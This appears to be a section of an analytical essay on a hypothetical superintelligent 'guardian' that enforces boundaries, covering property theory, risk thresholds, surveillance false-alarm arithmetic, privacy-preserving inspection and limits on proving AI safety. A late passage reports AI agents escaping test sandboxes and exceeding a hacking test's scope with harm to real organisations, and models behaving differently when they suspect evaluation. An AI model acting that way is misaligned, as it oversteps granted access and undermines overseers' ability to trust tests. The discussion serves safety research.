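Another of Coase's cases concerns a man whose neighbours built a high wall beside his chimneys and stacked timber on their roof. This blocked the flow of air, and smoke from his fires came back into his rooms. A jury awarded him £40, but the appeal judges overturned the award, reasoning that he caused the smoke by lighting the fires. Coase answered that both sides caused the problem, since removing either the wall or the fires would have kept smoke out of the rooms. The judges could blame the man only because they had already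 decided that his neighbours were entitled to the wall. A guardian would likewise have to decide what each agent is entitled to before it could work out who crossed whose boundary.

Lawyers have disputed Coase's treatment of the law. *What Did Ronald Coase Know about the Law of Tort?* (Campbell and Klaes, 2016) revisits Brian Simpson's attack on Coase's reading of the confectioner's case. Claeys's *Jefferson Meets Coase* defends an older view that natural property rights explain such disputes better than economics does. Even if that view is right, the guardian's makers would have to choose a theory of natural rights and build it in.

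The reciprocity argument is much weaker when applied to a stabbing. Stopping the attacker does frustrate him, but almost nobody thinks he had any claim to what he wanted. The argument is stronger where people disagree about the claims, as they do much more over noise, smoke and land than over stabbings.

### Keeping people out

Hale (1923) argued in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* that protecting property, which sounds like preventing interference, consists largely of interfering with non-owners, including those who would use the property peacefully. Hale imagined a man with no money and no land. The law allows him to eat, but he needs the owner's permission to eat any particular food or farm any particular field. He must therefore work on terms an owner will accept, or starve. Hale called this coercion but didn't condemn it. He thought some coercion was unavoidable,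 and that workers also coerce their employers by threatening to leave.

The philosopher Cohen made a similar argument in *Freedom and Money* about a woman who is too poor to visit her sister in Glasgow. She can board the train, but the conductor will put her off it. Poverty therefore exposes her to interference by other people, which defenders of the minimal state count as a loss of freedom. Cohen argued that an airline blocks a traveller who has no ticket in the same way that the state blocks one who has no passport.

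Under Yudkowsky's Sysop plan, there might be no conductor to remove a passenger without a ticket, because the carriage door would not open for her. That makes little difference if Cohen (1998) is right that no one can properly distinguish interference from prevention. Either way, a guardian could not work out from an instruction to minimise interference whether to help the railway or the passenger.

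Cohen did not claim that this makes a market society worse than others, since every society grants some freedoms and withholds others. *Mr. Morgan's Yacht*, an essay in a book honouring Cohen, accepts that property restricts the majority for the sake of owners but still finds some moral appeal in the idea of possession. It also warns that a conception of liberty without moral content may not explain why liberty matters. Both points seem right, and they may justify protecting property. But they are moral arguments for a particular arrangement, so a guardian's makers could not rely on them and still claim to be neutral.

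### How small a risk crosses a boundary

Nozick believed in lines around people, but had trouble drawing them when an action only might cause harm. One natural rule is that an action violates a person's rights if

p × H ≥ T

where p is the chance that it harms her, H is the size of the harm and T is a fixed threshold. The natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so T can't be more than a penny's worth of harm. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, to pick a figure, the rule then forbids anything with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a given bystander. That might rule out driving past her. Nozick found it hard to imagine a principled place for the line, although he allowed that some future theory might draw it using something other than probabilities.

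Nozick considered three ways to treat a risky act. A society could ban it and punish it even when nobody gets hurt, allow it if the person responsible compensates anyone who actually gets hurt, or allow it only if he compensates everyone he puts at risk. Nozick thought the third would be fairer than letting people impose normal risks on one another, but enormously cumbersome. A superintelligent guardian might manage the billions of tiny payments, but it would have to know what risks everyone had imposed on everyone else.

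Compensation can't excuse every boundary crossing. Nozick imagined a stranger who announces that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does. You would spend the month afraid, and others who were afraid but never got hurt would receive nothing. Compensation can also set too low a price. Suppose a family would sell its house for $300,000 and a developer would pay $500,000. If the developer may take the house and pay the family only $300,000, he keeps the whole $200,000 gain, which a negotiated sale would probably have divided. But a ban on every crossing without prior consent would forbid useful acts whose victims nobody could identify in advance. Nozick admitted that he had not found a precise rule between these extremes.

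The choice is easier for the disasters that most worry the guardian's supporters. A laboratory that risks releasing a plague that could kill everyone cannot promise compensation, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. Banning the work seems reasonable, but Nozick thought that people who ban a merely risky activity sometimes owe compensation to those they stop. His example is an epileptic whom the law forbids to drive. The epileptic might have driven all his life without hurting anyone, and the ban puts him at a serious disadvantage because nearly everybody else drives. A manufacturer with an unusually dangerous process has no such claim. By that test, a guardian would owe little to the few researchers it kept from building a rival superintelligence, but it might owe a good deal to ordinary people if it had to take away their powerful computers.

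Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's justification of the state fails at every step. A guardian founded by treaty wouldn't need that justification, but it would still have to address risk.

### Smoke, breath and small doses

The missing answer matters most from day to day in cases of pollution. Locke's followers have usually wanted governments to leave business alone, but Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argued that their theory presents "a different face" when applied to pollution. If any smoke that enters a person's lungs without her consent violates her rights, a strict guardian would have to close most factories. A reader of *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asked how much of a toxin one person may feed another, and whether exhaling carbon dioxide is acceptable.

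A risk threshold for each polluter doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a thousand factories each give everyone in a region of ten million people a one-in-a-million chance of fatal lung disease every year. A guardian that ignored risks below one in 100,000 would permit every factory, and together they would kill about 10,000 people a year. Nozick saw that somebody would have to choose which of the harmless-looking acts to permit. He noted that society lets trains run although they endanger passers-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough empty chambers would. Society permits trains because they are useful. A guardian that made the same exception would be judging which activities are worth some deaths.

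Nozick suggested letting polluting activities continue if the people who benefit could pay for the damage, and making them pay. Ordinary lawsuits would handle large harms, but if a firm did twenty cents' worth of damage to each person in the United States, no single victim would bother to sue, even though the total today would be nearly $70 million. Nozick proposed group lawsuits for such cases. He also admired the economist J. H. Dales's scheme of tradable rights to pollute, but regretted that a central body would have to set the total. Somebody would also have to decide who gets the permits, since giving them to existing factories would reward whoever polluted first and auctioning them would favour whoever had money.

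### Threats and persuasion

Neyman's ban on underhanded negotiation requires distinguishing threats from ordinary offers. Hale imagined a driver who asks a pedestrian for a thousand dollars in return for taking care to steer around him. Most people would call that a threat because the driver has a duty to steer around the pedestrian, even though he proposes only to withhold an effort. An employer who will pay wages only in return for work is making an offer, because he has no duty to pay them otherwise. The distinction therefore depends on a prior list of duties. If coercion means threatening to break the law, Hale pointed out, then every legal system forbids coercion by definition. If it means threatening to do something immoral, calling an act coercive adds nothing to calling it wrong.

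Nozick offered a test that helps in some of these cases. A neighbour who plans a hideous building solely so that you will pay him to abandon it gives you nothing for your money, because you would be as well off if he had never existed, and no worse off if everyone knew that such payments were impossible. The same goes for a blackmailer, who may charge only what he gives up by keeping quiet. A writer who has found a secret, for example, could ask for the royalties lost by leaving it out of a book. Neyman's imagined threat to draw Muhammad would fail this test, so his extra duty has a better basis than some of his readers thought.

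Persuasion is harder because it can change the standard by which people judge whether they are better off. Suppose an AI talks a man into leaving his family for a new religion. The AI has ruined him by his old standards and saved him by his new ones. Critch's formula doesn't count the change if it came from words he heard. The makers of a guardian could leave persuasion out of its mandate, but that would also favour whoever had the most persuasive AI.

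### Things that nobody owns yet

John Locke held that people come to own an unowned thing by mixing their labour with it. Nozick asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars thereby owns the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. He also asked why someone who mixes what they own with what they don't own wouldn't just lose what they own, as someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea loses the juice and doesn't gain the sea.

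Locke added that anyone who takes something must leave "enough and as good" for others. On a strict reading, this condition may forbid all permanent property. When things run short, the person who claims the last one leaves the next person nothing to claim, so the last claim is invalid. The claim before it then left nothing that anyone could validly claim, so it is invalid too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier claim back to the first. Nozick avoided this result by adopting a weaker condition, under which a claim must not leave others worse off through losing the use of the thing. This condition requires a baseline for judging whether someone is worse off, and Nozick said that the baseline needed more investigation than he could give it.

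The proposals for space differ. Yudkowsky's Sysop would hand out equal shares of the solar system, the AI Futures Project would issue tradable tickets, and Neyman would make everyone wait. A settler who is innocent under one scheme could count as an aggressor under another. Leaving space to humanity in common is no more neutral. Nozick observed that collective property needs justifying too, because its supporters must explain why the inhabitants of a region have rights to its minerals that people elsewhere lack.

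### Who counts as an agent

A guardian also needs to know who has boundaries. The reader who asked about toxins also asked when a foetus or a baby gets a boundary of its own. If the answer is conception, the guardian has a reason to stop abortions, but if the answer is birth, the guardian has a reason to protect a woman from anyone who tries to stop her from having one. Laws on this differ between countries and sometimes change. A single guardian protecting individuals everywhere would settle the question for every country, unless its makers left it out of the mandate and let each government decide.

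Children already born raise a different difficulty, because a parent who pulls a toddler out of the road crosses the child's boundary without consent. The guardian must allow parents to do much of this but stop them at some point. Children also pose a problem for one possible justification of everyday risks. The legal scholar Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to expose one another to normal dangers because each gains the freedom to do the same. Nozick replied that a child who dies from such a danger never received a comparable benefit.

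The guardian's makers have to choose which animal species count and what the guardian should protect them from. If rabbits had the same protection as people, the guardian would have to stop foxes from killing them. Even if it protected animals only from humans, it would still have to intervene on farms, as Dalrymple's guardian would if chickens were citizens.

Digital people could multiply these problems. If a woman copies herself, both women will remember buying the same house. If the copy is a new agent who owns nothing, she is in the position of Hale's man without money, and may have to work for the original in return for computing time. If they share everything equally, the original has lost half her property by creating someone. The woman may also have promised before the copying that the copy would work for her. Both will remember making that promise, and the guardian would have to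 decide whether it binds only the copy.

The hardest case may be a mind created inside somebody else's domain. A boundary around the computer leaves its owner free to do as he likes with what runs on it, while a boundary around the mind means that he is confining it, or at least housing it. Harm is reciprocal here too, because protecting the mind deprives the owner of the use of his machine. Leaving the mind alone isn't enough, since it will stop if he no longer pays for electricity. Nozick held that the owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea. A mind with nowhere else to run has at least as good a claim, especially against the person who created it. But people may disagree about whether the program is a person, as the sailor obviously is.

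### Starting from the body

Defenders of a minimal guardian can reply that it doesn't have to resolve most of this. People can recognise a massacre without a theory of property, and a body has a clearer boundary than a piece of land. The same reader guessed that natural boundaries like this might be enough to preserve life. In *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, Cohen (1986) separated the question of who owns a person from that of who owns the world, so people could agree that each person's body is her own and still disagree about land.

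This reply works well against the gravest dangers, such as murder, engineered plagues and wars of extermination, which are much of the reason for wanting a guardian. It doesn't entirely avoid questions of property, though, because people enforce property rights by using force on one another's bodies. When the conductor takes hold of the woman on the Glasgow train, a guardian of bodies must either stop him, which would make it hard for anyone to protect what they own, or let him continue, which accepts the present distribution of wealth. The guardian's makers could avoid this choice by having it act only against death and serious injury. The conductor could then remove the woman but not shoot her, and the guardian would be compatible with many systems of property.

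A rule that protects only people's bodies would still let Hale's hungry man starve, since nobody touches him. Nozick argued that a right to life is not a right to whatever one needs to live, because those things may belong to others. Dalrymple agreed in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* that clean air and clean water would probably need separate rules. A rule based on the body also doesn't work for minds that run on computers.

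### Borrowing the law

The guardian's makers could adopt existing law for everything beyond the body. Courts have ruled on smoke and noise for centuries, and they have subtler tools than a list of prohibitions. In one of Coase's cases, fumes from a chemical works discoloured a neighbour's matting. The judge refused to stop the works because the damage was accidental and occasional, but left the neighbour free to sue for money. A guardian that enforced such rulings would impose fewer of its makers' own opinions, and people could keep changing the rules through existing legislatures and courts.

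Taking the boundaries from existing law makes them more legitimate, at least in countries where people have some say over the law. It doesn't make them neutral, since existing law is what Hale was describing. Some of it also rests on accidents of history. Another court let a pub go on venting its cellar through a neighbour's well because the pub had done so for more than forty years, a reason Coase considered irrelevant to the economic problem. Existing law also gives little guidance on the questions where a guardian would need it most, such as who owns distant galaxies or whether a copy of a person inherits the original's house. When two governments claim the same place, as with Taiwan, the guardian has to choose whose law to use.

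### A line that different minds might agree on

Critch speculates that very different living things tend to settle on respect for boundaries, which might explain how agents could agree on boundaries without anyone imposing them. He thinks such respect may be what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Two people who have to meet in New York but can't talk beforehand may both go to Grand Central Station at noon, because each expects the other to think of it. Boundaries might work the same way, since an alien that made no sense of human ideas about dignity might still grasp that some things happen inside a person and others outside. If so, a guardian of boundaries would enforce something that many kinds of agent would have settled on anyway.

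Critch cites the Belmont Report, an American code of ethics that requires scientists to respect the autonomy of their human subjects, as an encouraging sign. But humans wrote it to protect other humans, so it is weak evidence about how unlike minds would treat each other. The treatment of chickens is better evidence, and it is discouraging, because people can see a chicken's skin as easily as a person's and still eat billions of chickens a year. Agents settle on a focal point when each needs the others' cooperation, and a much stronger agent may not need it.

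A focal point also works only where one answer stands out, such as skin or a river between two villages. No answer stands out between the confectioner's kitchen and the doctor's consulting room, or among the many possible limits on smoke. Where present possession is the obvious answer, it may be obvious only because somebody's ancestors took the land by force. Agreeing on it could prevent a war, which is worth a great deal, but it wouldn't make the division fair.

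### A floor under everyone

Dalrymple's resource floor answers the complaint about unfair shares more directly. If every agent is sure of enough to live on, the hungry man can refuse a bad employer, and mistakes in the first division of property do less damage. Even Nozick accepted a similar protection, holding that the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, even if the others dried up by chance. He thought this limit would almost never apply in a free market, because his baseline was so low. A guardian's makers could choose a higher one, and if space holds as much as the proposals assume, a tiny fraction of it would make everybody rich by present standards.

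A floor would not settle who owns everything above it. People who owned vastly more than others could still decide which projects went ahead and whom to admit to their property, so part of Cohen's complaint would remain. The makers would also have to specify who pays for the floor, which commits them to some redistribution. Yudkowsky's rule that creators must provide for each new citizen would stop people from adding claims on the floor by creating more citizens, but the guardian would first have to decide which creations were citizens.

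## How much power enforcement takes

Even if people agree on where every domain ends, the guardian still has to enforce the agreement. The power it needs depends on the hardest violation it has to stop, so removing easier duties from its mandate barely reduces that power. A town's police enforce hundreds of laws without being strong enough to stop an army. Tegmark's gatekeeper has only one duty, but it might have to control every computer on Earth to perform it.

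### What any reliable enforcer needs

A guardian might enforce only one rule, that nobody may release an engineered plague. To do so reliably, it has to find out about a plague, preferably before the release. It also has to be stronger than any coalition, because those responsible might be one biologist or an alliance of governments. It must limit rival AIs too, or a government with an equally capable AI could protect the biologist. Anyone planning to break the rule has reason to disable the guardian first, so it has to defend its computers, its power supply and the text of its mandate. It also has to keep becoming more powerful, because everyone else's technology keeps improving.

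A simple formula shows how quickly a lead can disappear. If a guardian starts out L times as strong as everyone else combined, and stands still while they double their strength every d years, they catch up after

d × log₂ L years

If d is one, a thousandfold lead lasts about ten years. The guardian can keep its lead by growing or by slowing everyone else down. Neyman chose growth, so that his watchman could gradually let other people have stronger AI. Goertzel's Nanny has to resist rapid changes to its own intelligence, so it would have to hold everyone else back.

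A guardian that must never fail to enforce the rule about plagues needs to control both rival AIs and growth, even though neither is in the rule. How much control it needs over each depends on whether attack or defence is easier and whether one violation would be irreversible.

| Need | Defence is easier and people can repair the harm | Attack is easier and one violation is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
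| Detection | Notice violations afterwards | Notice preparations, wherever they happen |
| Force | Enough to tip the balance towards the victim | More than everyone else combined |
| Limits on rival AIs | Few or none | No AI may come close to the guardian's strength |
| Self-protection | People can rebuild the guardian if it fails | The guardian can never be out of action |
| Growth | Keep up with the worst offenders | Stay ahead of everybody |

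Many harms can be only partly undone. Iraq conquered Kuwait in 1990, and a coalition drove its army out the following year. A guardian that only reversed invasions could monitor by satellite and intervene after an attack, though people would die before it acted. Nobody can reverse a plague in the same way.

Strong defences can also make a guardian's job harder. A community with impregnable defences doesn't need a guardian to protect it from its neighbours, but those defences also obstruct a guardian trying to free prisoners inside. If defenders can hold out with a tenth of the attacker's strength, the guardian needs ten times the community's strength to get in. Forethought's plan avoids this by putting the guardian aboard the probe, before the colonists have built any defences.

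### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known argument that humanity may face the right-hand column is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

Bostrom's example is an atomic bomb that is easy to make. A real one requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. If a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough, any inventive science student could have destroyed a city. Bostrom calls the present world order semi-anarchic because states cannot reliably stop every small group within their borders, no authority can reliably settle the most serious disputes between states, and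 a few of the world's billions of people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it. His hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves this semi-anarchic condition. He left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Most remedies fail against the easy bomb. Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die, governments can't confiscate all the glass and metal, and secrecy works only until other scientists make the same discovery. The remaining option is to watch everyone closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. In Bostrom's illustration, AI would interpret the sound and pictures from everyone's freedom tag in real time and alert human officers to anything suspicious. He estimated that if the cost fell to about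 US$140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thought the system might save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

The estimate covers watching individuals, but some black balls would tempt governments. If a new weapon let whichever state struck first destroy its enemy without retaliation, each state would have a reason to strike, however well it policed its own citizens. Bostrom thought that preventing this would require an authority able to overrule states, perhaps one with its own nuclear arsenal. He also argued that a state that refused to monitor its citizens, even out of respect for their privacy, would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates. This complicates the proposal for Neyman's watchman, which mostly leaves governments to deal with their own people.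 If one person in a private laboratory could kill billions, the watchman would have to make every government monitor its laboratories or monitor them itself.

Bostrom's argument is conditional, and he did not say whether such a system would be worth having. He also described more limited measures for particular dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine. When a danger depends on a bottleneck like this, a guardian can watch the bottleneck and leave most people alone. The hypothesis matters most for inventions that have no such bottleneck, such as those made from glass and batteries.

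He also worried that a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond, too little time to build a surveillance system. People could build one in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but somebody else might then switch it on, a risk he called "turnkey totalitarianism".

### Eight thousand plotters and eight million false alarms

Bostrom considered it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction if it were easy and that nothing could deter them. At exactly one in a million, a population of eight billion contains 8,000 plotters. Suppose a detector catches all of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. Then

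false alarms = (8,000,000,000 − 8,000) × 0.001 ≈ 8 million

chance that a flagged person is a plotter = 8,000 ÷ 8,008,000 ≈ 0.1%

The detector is right about 99.9% of innocent people but still flags a thousand of them for every plotter. Bostrom guessed that after a few major cities were destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. Arresting everyone this detector flagged would mean arresting ten times that many innocent people per plotter. If it made new errors every day, the average person would face a false alarm about once every three years.

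Further checks greatly reduce the risk of acting against innocent people. Suppose the guardian acts against someone only if every check flags them, and each check wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent people and misses 1% of plotters. If the errors are independent, the results are as follows.

| Number of checks | Innocent people flagged | Plotters missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 million | 80 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 159 |
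| 3 | 8 | 238 |

Three checks nearly eliminate the false alarms, but they let 238 of the 8,000 plotters through. If each could destroy one city, civilisation might survive, though terribly damaged. If any one of them could end civilisation, the guardian would need to keep each plotter's chance of escaping notice below about one in 800,000 to have less than a 1% chance of missing any. The checks' errors probably wouldn't be independent either. For example, a novelist researching a book about a plague might look suspicious to every check.

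A false alarm does much less harm if it leads to a closer look instead of an arrest. Bostrom suggested showing anonymised footage to 100 randomly chosen citizens and telling the authorities who was in it only if at least ten wanted an investigation. Eight million false alarms a day would require 800 million viewings a day, so AI would have to do nearly all the reviewing.

AI can already do this on a large scale with written records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million (about 1.9%), and Anthropic had its model Claude review them all. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. The millions of false alarms used computing time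 but didn't inconvenience anyone.

But an earlier, narrower search had missed one of those four incidents because it didn't cover the transcripts that contained it. A guardian could make the same mistake by failing to look in the right place. Its records would also be less complete, since people do a great deal that no transcript captures.

### Inspectors that forget

A guardian that looks at everything does not have to tell anyone what it sees. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that let people use sensitive information only for an agreed purpose. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing what else is in it. Showing a driver's licence to prove one's age does not meet this standard, because it also reveals one's name and address.

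For a guardian's inspector in a laboratory, their framework comes to five requirements:

- No person sees the laboratory's data while the inspector processes it.
- Nobody can work backwards from the verdict to the data.
- The laboratory cannot feed the inspector false data.
- Outsiders can confirm that the inspector ran the agreed program.
- Nobody can change the program without the consent of everyone with a stake in it.

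Arms control already relies on machines for much of its monitoring. According to AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly, with equipment such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's always-on cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) goes further, proposing that one country write a program that another must run on its AI systems' inputs and outputs. The second country can confirm that the program sends back almost nothing beyond "permitted" or "not permitted", and a multinational committee might use an isolated computer to examine whatever the program rejects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes secure computing clusters that likewise take in a lot of information and release only a little, such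 as a finding on compliance.

Human inspectors remember what they see. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that all sides can examine every byte of an inspection program and prove that it keeps nothing it doesn't need. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) extends the idea to AI models that keep no memory between uses, so that rivals who distrust each other could both give the model their secrets safely.

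A program that can answer only yes or no can still do harm if it is asked the wrong question. It could report whether a man is building a bomb, or whether he voted for the opposition. Limiting the output therefore protects people only as long as nobody changes the question, which makes the last of the five requirements the most important. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, 2017) gives the example of Thinthread, a surveillance system started by William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency. Thinthread encrypted data on individuals until a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked those protections.

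Forgetting also makes an inspector worse at its job. Three people might separately order DNA, buy equipment and rent a laboratory, each for an apparently innocent reason. An inspector that forgot each transaction after checking it would never connect them. The guardian could keep encrypted records and open them only under certain conditions, but then somebody would have to protect the records and the keys. The hardware is also a weak point. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) considers chips with sealed areas meant to keep data private even from the computer's owner, and finds it unclear whether the security assumptions behind them are acceptable.

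Structured transparency would resolve much of the complaint about surveillance if these problems can be solved. But it limits only what people learn from the guardian and does not reduce the guardian's force.

### Can anyone guarantee a narrow remit?

A guardian that limits rival AIs has to decide which new AIs are safe. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no procedure can decide this correctly for every possible program. The proof builds on Alan Turing's result from the 1930s that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever.

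Suppose a perfect harm-checker exists. For any program T, we could write a second program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful if T stops. The second program would harm people if and only if T stops, so we could use the harm-checker to determine whether T stops. Turing showed that no procedure can determine this for every program, so a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

Real computers have limited memory, so in principle one could run a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. This is impractical because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

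*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Cambridge research centre CSER, accepts the theorem but denies that it makes safety impossible, because nobody has to check every possible program. People can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers can likewise write a particular program whose behaviour is easy to verify.

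A guardian could apply this by admitting only AIs whose designers supply a proof of safety. The theorem rules out a checker that correctly labels every AI "safe" or "harmful", but not one that can also answer "don't know" and refuse entry. This is one of the two choices Sandberg offered the Sysop, to forbid whatever it could not check.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argued that formal methods work only for very restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence able to help with epidemics or poverty would have to run programs of any kind and take the state of the whole world as its input. CSER answers that even an AI better than people at everything they do need not be built to run arbitrary programs. CSER's argument is stronger on what is possible in principle. In practice, nobody can yet prove much about how the large neural networks behind today's leading AIs will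 act in the world, so a guardian that required such proofs would currently have to exclude all of those AIs. It might also have to exclude digital people, since copying a human brain doesn't produce a proof that the copy is harmless.

The guardian's own remit also needs a guarantee, but it is hard to state what to prove. Mathematical methods can prove some strong properties of ordinary software. ARIA describes code that comes with a proof, which a small trusted program checks. The proof covers every possible case, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody thought of. Engineers might prove that an inspector never sends more than one bit, or that a machine never fires without two keys. "Uses force only against people who are violating a boundary" is much harder to prove, because it refers to the world outside the computer and depends on what counts as a boundary, which people dispute.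 A designer can therefore hope to prove limits on the guardian's channels and permissions sooner than limits on its purposes. But the limits on channels and permissions have to be looser if the guardian must do more to stop an unforeseen attack.

### How well today's AIs keep within limits

Without proofs, designers have to rely on training and testing. Current AI agents offer some evidence of how well these work, because they often run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weak sandboxes, with something useful left outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier ones. With simple measures,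 including a description of the sandbox and its rules, models reached outside up to 96% less often.

Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, likewise reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, was less prone to escape its sandbox in controlled tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the older Mythos 5 exceeded the intended scope of a British government hacking test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and it was running without its usual safeguards against hacking.

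A guardian would need a much better record than these models have. Even if each such temptation carried only an independent 2% chance of a breach, an AI that faced 100 of them would have about an 87% chance of at least one breach. Breaches should be rarer in ordinary work, because Anthropic's sandbox scenarios are unusually tempting, but a guardian with power over everyone would also face unusual temptations.

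Testing is also getting harder to interpret because models often suspect that they are being tested, though this suspicion may not change how they behave. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal workings indicated that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from 36% or less for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

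Nobody could safely test a guardian in the situation that matters most, when it is too powerful to stop. Its makers could simulate that situation, but the guardian might recognise the simulation, and they could not observe the real situation without giving it that power.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides AI oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Most engineering depends heavily on investigating incidents, since people learn from crashes. If a guardian with a decisive strategic advantage failed seriously, investigators might need its permission to begin.

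These findings concern particular models in artificial settings, and newer models have done better than older ones. They don't show that a reliable guardian is impossible, but nobody today could honestly offer the guarantee Forethought asks for.

### Many watchers instead of one

Peterson and colleagues oppose having a single enforcer. They argue that anyone who knew how to give one superintelligence the right goals should instead use that ability to prevent any AI from taking over, and should spread the technology among many owners with different aims. They see civilisation as a superintelligence made of people, companies and machines that mostly deal with each other voluntarily, and they would strengthen it rather than replace it with a benevolent dictator. Their model is the United States Constitution, whose framers tried to avoid tyranny rather than design an ideal government.

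One proposed alternative to a guardian is an "active shield", an idea from Drexler. Many automatic watchers would monitor dangerous technology and one another, and would reveal information to humans only when someone crossed a threshold everyone had agreed on beforehand. Anyone could inspect the designs, and all the parties would switch on their watchers at the same time. If a watcher malfunctioned, the others would take physical action against it.

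Formal security removes some of the needs in the table. Peterson and colleagues point out that a formally secure computer system stays secure however clever the attacker is, because there is no flaw to find. A guardian that defended such systems wouldn't have to keep growing to out-think every hacker. Their best example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a mathematical proof of security and survived a full-scale mock attack. But the proof assumes that the hardware works as described, and a manufacturer could hide a trap door in a chip.

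The other needs remain. In the proposal's own words, the finished shield would hold "an effective monopoly of force", so people would face as much power as under a guardian, but divided among many machines. This division protects them only as long as no group of watchers can overpower the rest. Dalrymple's coalition depends on the same condition.

Somebody also has to build the shield in time. Once a design exists, whoever can build it first may be tempted to attack before the others are ready, and each side may strike because it fears the other will. Peterson and colleagues call this a Hobbesian trap and say they see no simple answer to it. They agree with Bostrom that a sudden takeover by one AI is more likely than a gradual transition. A gradual transition would be safer, and it would suit their plan far better because many owners could then acquire powerful AIs at about the same time.

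Secure software has spread slowly because the world has already spent trillions of dollars on insecure systems, and Peterson and colleagues thought that even a 3% loss of performance would put most users off a secure replacement. They expected companies to keep patching their old systems until attacks became much more sophisticated, for example through software that could discover new flaws by itself. AI now does this, and Kovacs reports that Mythos 5.2 has become better at it. That gives companies a stronger reason to switch, and ARIA hopes that AI will also make verified software faster and cheaper to produce.

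An open system governed by its members can also change its own rules. In 2016 a hacker exploited a flawed program on Ethereum, a shared computing network that no single company runs, and took about US$60 million worth of its currency. The network's members adopted a new version of the software that reversed the theft. Peterson and colleagues call this a terrible precedent, because nobody was supposed to be able to override the network's rules. If such a system guarded the whole world, its members' power to undo a disaster might be reassuring, but a majority could use the same power to take a minority's property.

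The shield would therefore suffice if several powers developed the necessary technology at the same time, switched it on together and stayed roughly equal, and if no attack could do irreversible damage before the watchers reacted. The last condition is hardest to meet for engineered germs, which secure software does not stop. Peterson and colleagues think that preventing a biological attack would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state. Their plan would need just as many cameras, but would keep the recordings out of any one government's hands.

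## Whether people are free under a guardian they cannot remove

A guardian that works exactly as its makers intended might stop a woman only once in her life, when she tries to burn down a neighbour's barn. She loses almost no freedom if freedom is the absence of interference, which philosophers call negative liberty. But if freedom is the absence of a master, she is unfree every day of her life, because the guardian is strong enough to stop her from doing anything and nobody could prevent it from doing so.

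The philosopher Philip Pettit is the best-known modern defender of the second view, which philosophers call republicanism (unrelated to the American party). In Pettit's theory, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if the people it affects have no control over it. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) repeats Pettit's example of a horse that goes where it likes, but only because its rider lets it. Laws interfere with people too, but Pettit doesn't count a democracy's laws as domination as long as citizens can effectively contest them.

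### A kind master

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), Robert Sparrow uses Pettit's theory to argue that this would be a disaster even if the computers were kind owners. His argument is about any friendly superintelligence and doesn't depend on how often the AI acts, so it also applies to a guardian that rarely acts.

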